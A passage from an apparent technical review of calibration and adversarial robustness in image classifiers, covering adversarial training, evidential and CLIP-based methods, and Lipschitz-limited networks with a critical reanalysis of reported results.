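They prove that this is approximately equivalent to seeking the most accurate predictions while keeping the average difference from the old model below a fixed limit. A smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a stricter limit. The best possible predictions under such a limit are $\lambda\,p(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the true class probabilities.

The new model therefore inherits part of the old model's miscalibration, and the more closely it agrees with the old model, the more it inherits. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.7 for some images and the old model gives 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ideal new model gives 0.8, so half of the overconfidence remains.

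In one experiment, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained a new one on 2,000, including the original 1,000. For each method, they chose the setting that disagreed least with the old network, among those at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. Ordinary retraining changed 52.0% of the predictions, label smoothing 47.9%, co-distillation 44.6%, and distillation from the old network 29.1%. These rates are high because the networks were trained on so few images. They also measure agreement only with the old network, so they do not show whether two new networks with different seeds would agree better with each other.

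### Calibration during training in 2026

*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, October 2026) proposes a much simpler way to build calibration into training than AR-AdaLS. The method updates the network's last layer with a lower learning rate than the other layers, so that the last layer changes more slowly and corrects the confidence. It leaves the labels and the loss unchanged, and needs neither attacks nor a separate set of images for calibration.

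They compared it with label smoothing and temperature scaling on ResNet-101 networks that they trained from scratch. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-100, with the Brier score summed over the classes. (A model that gives all 100 classes the same probability would score 0.99.)

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Brier score, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Brier score, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
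| Ordinary training | 65.0% | 0.60 | 45.9% | 0.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 65.0% | 0.53 | 45.9% | 0.81 |
| Label smoothing | 65.8% | 0.48 | 47.1% | 0.71 |
| Slower last layer | 70.5% | 0.41 | 44.1% | 0.77 |

The slower last layer did best on clean images, but its accuracy was also more than 5 points higher than with ordinary training, so calibration alone does not explain its better Brier score. On corrupted images, it was less accurate than the other methods, and plain label smoothing ranked first among all methods tested.

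On corrupted CIFAR-10 images and rotated house numbers, matrix scaling performed best instead. This correction is applied after training and replaces the single temperature with a learned linear transformation of all the scores. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it reached a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for temperature scaling and 0.42 for label smoothing. Label softening had a large benefit on corrupted data in the experiments of Qin and colleagues, but the benefit therefore depends on the dataset and on the correction it is compared with.

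None of the methods in this comparison adapts the labels to an image's adversarial distance. Kalampalikis and colleagues mention calibration under attack only as future work. In that setting, the last layer would have to account for the worst outcome of training the rest of the network.

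## What adversarial training does to confidence and stability

Adversarial training, the standard defense against adversarial examples, trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels, whereas AR-AdaLS uses attacks only to sort the training images. In experiments by Chiron and colleagues, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.3% to 61.9%.

Its effect on calibration is less clear. One large comparison found adversarially trained networks less overconfident than ordinary ones, another found most of them badly underconfident, and Chiron and colleagues found theirs more overconfident. Differences in what the studies measured explain most of this conflict.

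### The training loop

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for the training loss and $\varepsilon$ for the size limit of the attack. For each image $x$ with label $y$, the inner part searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Training repeats both steps on every batch because a change that harms the current network may be harmless to the next version.

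Engineers solve the inner problem approximately, usually with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD computes how the loss depends on every pixel value, moves the image in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if it leaves the allowed range. The most common limit is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means that no color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8.

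With ten PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as long as usual. Kireev and colleagues mostly used a single step, which is enough for small attacks and only doubles the computation.

### Three results that seem to conflict

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. It defines overconfidence as a network's average confidence on the images it gets wrong. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, on clean images as well as attacked ones. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because some of the adversarially trained networks had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked.

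Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. The 0.67 cannot be a standard ECE, because most of the ordinary networks are right about 95% of the time and are very confident, so their confidence can exceed their accuracy by only about 5 points. The claim that adversarial training improves ECE on clean images depends on this number, but the finding about confidence on wrong answers does not. Grabinski and colleagues also say elsewhere in the paper that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated on clean data.

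The 71 networks came from a public collection that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench*. They also measured the calibration of CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The average ECE was 21%, and one network's was 70%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Most of the networks were underconfident, since the temperature that minimized their ECE was below 1. Only the ordinary network and one whose training explicitly maximizes the margin were overconfident.

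Chiron and colleagues trained their own networks, all ResNet-18s, and averaged the results of three runs. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy | Same gap divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95% | 0.28% | 4.72% | +4.70 points | 0.67 |
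| Adversarial | 86.99% | 61.88% | 7.67% | +7.63 points | 0.59 |

The ECE and the signed gap are almost equal in both rows, so both networks are overconfident at nearly every confidence level. The adversarially trained network is the more overconfident of the two.

### Confidence on wrong answers and confidence overall

A network can have low confidence on its mistakes and still be overconfident on average. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $c_{\text{right}}$ the average confidence on correct predictions and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ the average confidence on wrong ones. Then

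$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)\,c_{\text{wrong}} - a\,(1-c_{\text{right}})$$

Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence by $c_{\text{wrong}}$ alone. The overall gap also depends on the network's error rate and its confidence when it is right. Three invented networks show how much the two measures can differ.

| Network | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Overall gap |
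|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 98% | 80% | +2.1 points |
| Adversarially trained, A | 85% | 80% | 50% | −9.5 points |
| Adversarially trained, B | 85% | 97% | 65% | +7.2 points |

Both adversarially trained networks are less confident on their mistakes than the ordinary network, as Grabinski and colleagues found. But network A is badly underconfident overall, like most of the networks in RobustBench. Network B, like the network that Chiron and colleagues trained, is more overconfident overall than the ordinary network.

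Network B has a larger gap than the ordinary network only because it makes three times as many mistakes. The same thing happened in the real experiment. Adversarial training raised the error rate from 7.1% to 13.0%, a factor of about 1.85, while the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by a factor of 1.62. In proportion to its errors, the adversarially trained network was slightly less overconfident than the ordinary one (Chiron and colleagues' results, last column). This suggests that the ECE got worse because accuracy fell, not because adversarial training harmed confidence itself. Even so, anyone who relies on the adversarially trained network's probabilities gets values that are too high by 7.6 points on average.

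### Attack size and length of training

The measure does not explain why most RobustBench networks are underconfident overall while Chiron and colleagues' network is overconfident. Adversarial training probably has two opposing effects on confidence.

Adversarial training lowers confidence. A network trained on attacked images learns to match its confidence to its accuracy on those images, where it is often wrong. Suppose its accuracy and confidence are both 62% under attack, and its accuracy on clean images is 87%. Its confidence would have to rise by 25 points on clean images to match its accuracy. If it rises by only 10, the network is underconfident by 15 points. The stronger the attack used in training, the more confidence has to rise on clean images.

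Memorization, by contrast, raises confidence. Late in training, a large network may fit even the attacked versions of its training images. It then makes few mistakes on them, and raising its confidence further reduces the loss, just as in ordinary training.

The size of the attack is consistent with the first effect. On a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 3.5 times the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench uses for Euclidean attacks. Croce and colleagues found that, before any correction, networks trained to resist Euclidean attacks can be better calibrated than ordinary ones. This advantage disappeared after temperature scaling, so it came from the overall scale of the confidence. For networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, temperature scaling removed most but not all of the excess calibration error.

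Chiron and colleagues evaluated their network against Euclidean attacks but do not state the size of the attacks used in training. They trained it for 200 epochs and the ordinary network for 100. The best entries in RobustBench use extra data, early stopping or weight averaging, all of which can limit memorization. Longer training without these additions could have made the network overconfident, but the comparison does not isolate this cause. Measuring the signed gap after every epoch, for several attack sizes, would show whether underconfidence turns into overconfidence as the network starts to memorize.

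### Corrupted images

Ordinary networks are more overconfident on corrupted images than on clean ones, so a method that lowers confidence has more to gain there. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against much smaller attacks than usual and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. (They chose the attack size that gave the best accuracy on the corruptions, so the accuracies may be slightly flattering.)

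| Training | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | ECE, corrupted | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 11.3% | 0.65 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 0.62 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 93.6% | 83.4% | 10.5% | 5.8% | 0.63 |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points and the ECE on corrupted images by about 6 points. Fewer mistakes account for nearly all of the drop in ECE, which fell almost in proportion to the error rate (last column). After temperature scaling, the ratio of ECE to error rate differs more between the networks. It is 0.44 for the ordinary network, 0.39 for the $\ell_\infty$ version and 0.35 for the Euclidean one, so training on small attacks does seem to improve the confidence itself a little.

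The result did not carry over fully to larger photographs. On corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes, training against Euclidean attacks lowered the ECE only from 10.0% to 9.4%, and training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks raised it to 12.4%. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

Stronger attacks in training reduced the ECE on CIFAR-10-C further but also lowered accuracy. The network classified 82.7% of the corrupted images correctly when trained with a limit of 1/255, but only 73.8% with the usual 8/255, slightly less than with ordinary training. Kireev and colleagues expected the ECE to keep falling, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. The loss of confidence makes the RobustBench networks underconfident on clean images, but up to a point it improves calibration on corrupted ones.

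### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Some uses, such as refusing to answer when confidence is low, depend more on ranking correct predictions above wrong ones in confidence than on whether predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. Temperature scaling has little effect on it.

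Grabinski and colleagues report this measure for a wide residual network with and without adversarial training.

| Training | Clean images | PGD attack | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

On clean images, the ordinary network's confidence separates its mistakes from its correct answers slightly better. Under PGD, its wrong answers have the higher confidence in 72% of the pairs. This is unsurprising, since PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has flipped, which increases the network's confidence in the wrong answer. The ordinary network's confidence remains informative under the Square attack, which makes random changes and does not use the network's internal computations.

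Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit to the kind of attack used in training. They also found that networks with a modified method of shrinking the image between layers, or with activation functions that adapt during training, had high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in wrong ones more reliably than other adversarially trained networks. The finding about activation functions is tentative because only one network in the collection had adaptive ones.

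### Losses that act on confidence directly

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to predict the correct label for every attacked image, but its loss has no term for confidence. Several variants add one, with different targets for the network's confidence on attacked images.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed in 2020, aims to make a network's confidence on attacked images as low as possible. As Grabinski and colleagues summarize the method, the target for an attacked image is the uniform distribution, while a clean image keeps its ordinary label. With ten classes, the ideal confidence on an attacked image is therefore 10%. The network learns to signal that something is wrong, but not to find the right answer under attack. This is useful if the system can refuse to answer or call in a person. If it has to answer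 every time, the method gives up much of the purpose of adversarial training, which is to classify attacked images correctly.

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tries to keep the margin of the correct class large under attack. Its loss adds two terms to the cross-entropy, one that raises the margin at attacked points and one that stops the margin from collapsing between the clean image and the attacked one. The motivation is a proof that links calibration to robustness. If $m_\varepsilon$ is the smallest margin that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ can produce and $K$ is the number of classes, then

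$$\text{ECE} \le (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-m_\varepsilon}\right]$$

A network with large margins everywhere, even under attack, must therefore have a small ECE, but such a network is almost never wrong. A misclassified image has a margin of zero or less, so it contributes at least 1 to the average. With ten classes and an error rate of 13%, the right-hand side is at least 9 × 0.13 = 1.17, which is already above the maximum possible ECE of 1. Counting the 38% of images that Chiron and colleagues' network got wrong under attack would push it above 3. At the present accuracy of adversarially trained networks, the bound allows any amount of miscalibration, so whether the extra terms help has to be tested by experiment.

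### Training on evidence

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, also want predictions to stay the same under attack, along with the amount of evidence behind them. Their network gives each class a non-negative amount of evidence. Adding 1 to each amount gives numbers $\alpha_k$, and the probability of a class is its $\alpha_k$ divided by their sum. For three classes, evidence of 8, 1 and 0 gives $\alpha_k$ values of 9, 2 and 1, and probabilities of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. Values of 90, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities with ten times the total. The $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the probabilities themselves are.

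The loss has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha^{\text{adv}})$$

The first term fits the correct label on the clean image and penalizes evidence for the wrong classes. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes any difference $D$ between the evidence for the clean image and the evidence for its attacked version. The attack also changes to search for the input that distorts the evidence most, rather than the one with the highest classification loss.

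Sournac and colleagues compared this method, EV-AT, with six other kinds of adversarial training. Their main score, AUGRC, imagines a system that rejects its least certain answers. For every possible threshold, it takes the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, and then averages these shares, so lower is better. The score mixes two things. If $a$ is the accuracy, $e$ the error rate and $u$ the AUROC from above, with the system's own certainty score in place of confidence, then

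$$\text{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + a\,e\,(1-u)$$

Solving for $u$ separates how well a method ranks its answers from how often it is right. The next table shows the results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation, using the published averages over three runs. The attack is AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT both penalize differences between clean and attacked predictions, and TRADES-AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training.

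| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUGRC × 100 under attack | $u$, clean | $u$, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT withstand more attacks than plain adversarial training but are worse at ranking their mistakes. This supports Sournac and colleagues' main finding that higher robust accuracy does not reliably bring better uncertainty estimates. EV-AT avoids most of this loss and ranks its answers about as well as plain adversarial training. Its better score comes from making fewer mistakes.

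EV-AT also perturbs the network's weights, which accounts for part of the improvement. In a test with another kind of data augmentation, removing this perturbation worsened the score, averaged over clean and attacked images, from 6.7 to 8.2. Plain adversarial training scored 7.9 in that test. The main comparison does not include an ordinary network or report ECE, so it cannot show whether adversarial training itself improves calibration.

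### Adversarial training of CLIP

The same idea is also useful for models without a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions, classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it needs no training on the specific classes. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found that attacks often made CLIP more certain than it had been about the clean image.

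The method treats the similarity between image and text as evidence and retrains CLIP's image encoder. The loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a penalty for differences between the Dirichlet distributions for the attacked and clean images. The model was trained on one dataset of small photographs and tested on 16 datasets, with an attack limit of 1/255.

| Training | Average clean accuracy | Average accuracy under AutoAttack |
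|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| Plus penalty on probabilities | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| Plus penalty on evidence | 54.2% | 30.6% |

Matching the evidence gave clean accuracy 10 points higher than plain adversarial training did, while matching the probabilities gave almost no improvement. The penalty is not symmetric between clean and attacked images, and reversing it lowered clean accuracy to 36.7% and accuracy under attack to 24.4%.

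The method did worse than cross-entropy alone on images unlike those CLIP usually handles. Its accuracy under attack was 2.3% on satellite photographs, compared with 11.4% for cross-entropy alone, and 29.5% on microscope images of tissue, compared with 46.8%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor performance on such images, which leaves little of value for the penalty to preserve.

In a test with stronger attacks, they report a lower ECE than for competing methods, though only as points on a chart. There is reason to be cautious about using penalties of this kind to calibrate a network, because they compare two of its outputs with each other and never with how often it is right. If the two outputs matched perfectly, an attack would not change the predicted class, and the attacked predictions would be exactly as well calibrated as the clean ones. In practice, average accuracy fell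 from 54% to 31% under attack. Confidence would have to fall by as much to stay calibrated, and the penalty discourages this.

### Stability between adversarially trained runs

The findings discussed so far lead to two contradictory expectations about whether adversarial training makes predictions more stable under retraining. If predictions flip because retraining moves the decision boundary, adversarial training should make them more stable. In Chiron and colleagues' experiment, a change of size 0.5 or less was enough to make the network wrong on almost every image after ordinary training, but not on 62% of images after adversarial training. If retraining moved the boundary as far as it does with ordinary training, far fewer predictions would flip.

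The disagreement theorem implies the opposite. If the votes of repeated runs are calibrated, two runs disagree with each other as often as a single run is wrong. Adversarial training raised the error rate on clean images from 7% to 13%, so disagreement should nearly double.

The two predictions can't both be right. Either the boundary shifts further between adversarially trained runs, or these runs tend to make the same mistakes, which would make their votes overconfident. Training the network twice and counting the disagreements on clean images would show which is right. Chiron et al. and Sournac et al. trained each CIFAR-10 network three times, but they report how much the accuracy varied, not how often the runs disagreed.

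In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one robust network usually fool other robust networks too, which suggests that these networks share mistakes, at least under attack. The networks differ in more than their random seed, so copies of one network that differ only in seed would presumably share even more weaknesses. An ensemble of such copies might then agree on a wrong answer to an attacked image.

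Robust accuracy can also vary between runs much more than clean accuracy. In Sournac and colleagues' benchmark, the standard deviation of robust accuracy over three runs was below 1 point for most combinations of method and data augmentation. But for TRADES with one kind of augmentation it was 7.8 points, while that of clean accuracy was 1.0. A spread this large would arise if one run fell about 13 points below two equal ones. Three runs are too few to show how common such failures are, but an engineer who checked only clean accuracy could easily miss one. Similarly, Le and Cao's small networks had nearly equal accuracy but very different certified robustness.

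An update can make a model vulnerable to attacks on inputs that were safe before, even when robust accuracy is steady. Suppose a company replaces a model with a robust accuracy of 55% with one that reaches 57%. The new model may resist attacks on every image the old one did, plus a few more. But it may also fail under attack on as many as 43% of the test images that the old model classified correctly under attack, measured as a share of the whole test set. If the two models' successes were independent, that share would be 24%. The two robust accuracies are the same in each case, so the company has to count the images that only the old model classified correctly under attack, much as the disagreement rate counts changed predictions on clean images.

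## Limiting how fast a model's output can change

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack, but it cannot prove that any particular image is safe, because an untried attack might still succeed. Limiting how fast the network's scores can change provides such a proof. The limit also restrains the network's confidence, which comes from the same scores, so Chiron and colleagues use it to obtain both robustness and calibration.

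### The guaranteed safe distance

A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of scores. With $L = 4$, for example, changing an image by a distance of 0.1 moves the scores by at most 0.4, measured as a Euclidean length.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turn this limit into a distance within which no attack can succeed. An attack of size $\|\delta\|_2$ does most harm by lowering the top score by some amount $a$ and raising a rival's score by $b$. The margin then shrinks by $a + b$, but the Lipschitz constant requires that $a^2 + b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2$. The sum is largest when $a$ and $b$ both equal $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$, which makes a total of $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. As long as this total is smaller than the margin, the prediction cannot change,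 so

$$\text{safe distance} = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a margin of 2 and $L = 4$, the safe distance is 0.35. The true adversarial distance is at least this large and may be much larger.

One reason for the gap is that engineers rarely know the smallest valid $L$. It is too hard to compute for a large network, but multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound. For example, two layers that stretch distances by at most 3 each can stretch them by at most 9 together. This bound is usually far too high, because the layers reach their maximum stretch in different directions. In a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee a median distance of only 0.012, while the median successful attack was 0.97, about 80 times as large.

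The guarantee becomes much tighter if training takes $L$ into account. Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\sqrt{2}\,c\,L$ to the score of every wrong class during training, so the network has to reach a safe distance of $c$ before an image counts as correctly classified. The median guaranteed distance rose to 1.02, and successful attacks were typically only 1.7 times as large as the guarantee. On the SVHN house numbers, the method lowered a larger network's clean accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4% but raised its accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 from 21% to 55%. A simpler penalty on the stretch of each weight matrix did not help, with 20% accuracy under the same attacks. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, a step between layers that rescales the signal and can undo the limit.

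### What temperature scaling leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling does not move the decision boundary. It also leaves the safe distance unchanged, because it divides both the margin and $L$ by $T$. The next table shows this for a network with $L = 4$ and an image with scores of 4, 2 and 1.

| Temperature | Scores | Confidence | Margin | L | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2 | 0.98 | 4 | 8 | 0.35 |
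| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 2 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 |

Temperature scaling can repair or ruin a network's calibration without affecting its vulnerability, so good calibration doesn't imply robustness, or the reverse. Chiron and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 0.3%, and improving its calibration with temperature scaling would not change that. Their network with $L = 1$ withstands attacks on 47% of the test images, but its confidence is 23 points too low.

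The value of $L$ alone is an equally poor measure of robustness. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) points out that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with $L = 1$ and exactly the same decision boundary. A limit on $L$ therefore makes a network more robust only through its effect on training. A low limit still allows complicated boundaries. In the same paper, a network with $L = 1$ was trained on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it matched 99.96% of the labels, which is possible only by memorizing them.

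### How a limit changes what the network learns

The training loss depends on confidence, and a limit on $L$ restricts how much confidence the network can gain from a given difference between images. Suppose there are only two classes, and two images of different classes lie at a distance of 1 from each other. With $L = 1$, the margin can change by at most 1.41 between them, so if both images get the same margin, it is at most 0.71, which gives a confidence of at most 0.67. With $L = 4$ the confidence can reach 0.94, and with $L = 32$ it can be practically 1.

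Under a tight limit, the network reduces its loss most by relying on large differences between images and gains little from fitting fine ones. Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points, each with a large cluster and a small one that holds a tenth of the points. They varied a factor in the loss, which has the same effect as changing the limit $L$. The trained network ignored the small clusters as if they were noise when the factor was low, but fitted them when it was high.

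Rescaling a network's scores after training doesn't change the features it has learned. Chiron and colleagues found that the network with $L = 1$ was best calibrated when they multiplied its scores by about 1.85. But training a new network with a limit of 1.85 would not have made it calibrated, since even a network trained with $L = 4$ was underconfident by 13 points. A looser limit lets the network learn finer differences and become more accurate, so its confidence has to rise further to match its accuracy. Among the networks trained with a fixed limit, the one with $L = 32$ was best calibrated.

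### Finding the limit during training

Since nobody can read the right limit off a network trained with another one, Chiron and colleagues' method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), adjusts it as training proceeds. They hold back 10% of the training images. After each epoch, they find the temperature $T$ that best calibrates the network on these images and update the limit:

$$L \leftarrow \frac{L}{T}$$

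If the network is overconfident, $T$ is above 1 and the limit $L$ tightens. For example, a temperature of 1.1 lowers $L$ from 40 to 36.4. If the network is underconfident, $L$ rises instead, to 44.4 at a temperature of 0.9. Each of the network's 18 layers with adjustable limits may stretch distances by a factor of at most $L^{1/18}$, which is only 1.22 for $L = 34.66$, the value that LiST reached on CIFAR-10.

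A network with random initial weights is underconfident, so $L$ rises quickly at first. As the network learns to tell the classes apart, it becomes overconfident and $L$ slowly falls. The search ends when $L$ varies by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs. This took about 2,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 epochs of training for the ordinary network.

In the second phase, LiST fixes $L$ and trains for another 100 epochs on all the images, including those held back. Chiron and colleagues justify this with upper bounds on the gap between training and test performance, which grow with $L$ and shrink as the square root of the number of images grows. Adding back the held-out 10% lowers these bounds by about 5%. They conclude that the second phase cannot make the network generalize worse, but lowering an upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap. The phase had little effect in their experiments.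 Clean accuracy rose by 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.52 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the ECE rose slightly, from 1.52% to 1.61%.

Chiron and colleagues prove that a calibrated limit exists if the trained network changes continuously with $L$. Networks are underconfident when the limit is very low and overconfident when it is very high, so the best temperature must equal 1 somewhere in between. Whether this happens at only one value of $L$ is an open question. On CIFAR-10, starting values of $L$ between 0.01 and 10 all led to final limits within 3% of each other, so if there are several calibrated limits, LiST consistently reached the same one in these runs.

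### Results on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy is again accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean limit of 0.5. The fourth column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions that remain correct under the attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving share | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 75% | 23.0% | −23.0 points |
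| L = 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 66% | 13.5% | −13.5 points |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 54% | 3.2% | −3.2 points |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 48% | 1.6% | +1.5 points |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 37% | 5.5% | +5.5 points |
| LiST | 86.6% | 43.3% | 50% | 0.79% | −0.2 points |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 69% | 1.17% | +0.1 points |

A tighter limit always makes correct predictions harder to overturn, but it also reduces their number. Robust accuracy therefore peaks at $L = 4$ among the fixed limits shown, where the network is still badly underconfident. LiST settles at a looser limit, with a much lower ECE but 8.5 points less robust accuracy than at $L = 4$. Its error rate is 13.4%, nearly double the 7.1% from ordinary training.

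The last row shows how a user can choose a more robust network. During training, the loss subtracts an offset of 3 from the score of the correct class, so the network has to learn larger margins. This would tend to make it overconfident on the held-out images, which are scored without the offset, so LiST would tighten the limit. Robust accuracy is 9.7 points higher and clean accuracy is 9.7 points lower, with a similar ECE.

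LiST also provides guarantees, though mostly for small changes. Chiron and colleagues report the share of images with a correct prediction and a safe distance of at least 36/255 (about 0.14), a customary size. With $L = 34.66$, this distance requires a margin of 6.9, and so a confidence of at least 99.1%. LiST met both conditions on 34.5% of the test images, and on 63.1% with the offset. At $L = 128$ the share was only 0.8%, although AutoAttack failed on 33% of the images even when allowed changes more than three times as large. The guarantee evidently becomes very loose when the limit is high.

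LiST arrives at a tighter limit when it has less data. Trained on 1,000 images instead of 50,000, it ended at $L = 5.2$, with an ECE of 2.2% and a clean accuracy of 52.5%. A small training set is easier to memorize, which probably makes overconfidence appear at a lower $L$. In single runs on the full datasets, LiST had an ECE of 1.6% and a clean accuracy of 57.3% on CIFAR-100, and an ECE of 2.1% and a clean accuracy of 42.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Chiron and colleagues did not test it on full-size photographs.

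### Two different results for the same method

A second table in the paper, which compares the two phases and the training set sizes, gives LiST an ECE of 1.27% on CIFAR-10 after the second phase, instead of 0.79%. Chiron and colleagues do not explain the difference. Measuring after a different phase would not account for it, because the ECE after the first phase is higher still, at 1.34%.

The 1.27% also cannot come from one of the three runs that averaged 0.79%. Those runs had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, which puts 1.27% three standard deviations from their mean, and no value in a set of three can be more than 1.42 standard deviations from the mean. The share of images with a guaranteed distance of 0.14 is also five standard deviations lower, at 25.8% instead of 34.5%. The second table must describe other networks, perhaps trained with different settings, even though $L$ is 34.66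 in both cases.

LiST has half the ECE of the network with a fixed limit of $L = 32$ if its ECE is 0.79%, but most of this advantage disappears if it is 1.27%. Even a perfectly calibrated network would have a nonzero ECE on 10,000 test images by chance. This would be about 0.7% if two thirds of its predictions had a confidence around 98.5% and the rest were spread evenly over the lower bins (out of 15). An ECE of 0.79% therefore leaves almost no room for improvement, while 1.27% reflects slight but real overconfidence, since the average confidence was 1.25 points above the accuracy.

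### Correcting the confidence afterwards instead

Chiron and colleagues compare all methods without temperature scaling because they want to measure the calibration that training itself produces. A comparison with networks whose confidence has been corrected after training would be more useful to someone who only needs a robust and calibrated network. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy or robustness, so the paper already contains most of the numbers needed for this comparison.

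The network with $L = 4$ is underconfident at nearly every confidence level, so a single temperature below 1 should remove most of its calibration error. It would keep its clean accuracy of 78.2% and robust accuracy of 51.8%, close to the 76.9% and 53.0% of LiST with the offset. Its guarantees are also almost as good, with a safe distance of 0.14 on 62.1% of the images. The adversarially trained network has about the same clean accuracy as LiST without the offset but is overconfident by 7.6 points. A temperature above 1 should correct most of that and leave its robust accuracy at 61.9%, compared with 43.3% for that version of LiST, but the network would still have no useful guarantee.

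LiST is therefore not the only way to get both properties together, and it probably doesn't give the best robust accuracy. But it needs only one training run to find a limit, instead of one per candidate, and it can return the held-out images to the training set.

Chiron and colleagues also argue that the calibrated limit marks a natural balance between accuracy and robustness. But temperature scaling can largely calibrate a network trained with any limit, so calibration is no reason to prefer a limit of 34.66 to one of 4. It only identifies the limit at which the network needs no correction, and that limit depends on the offset in the loss.

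A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of changes to the input, but retraining changes the weights, so the method is not designed to keep predictions stable under retraining. In Chiron and colleagues' runs, robustness varied more with LiST than with a fixed limit. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was 1.08 points for LiST and 0.13 points for $L = 32$. As with adversarial training, the higher error rate could also make runs disagree more.

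### Other networks with limited slopes

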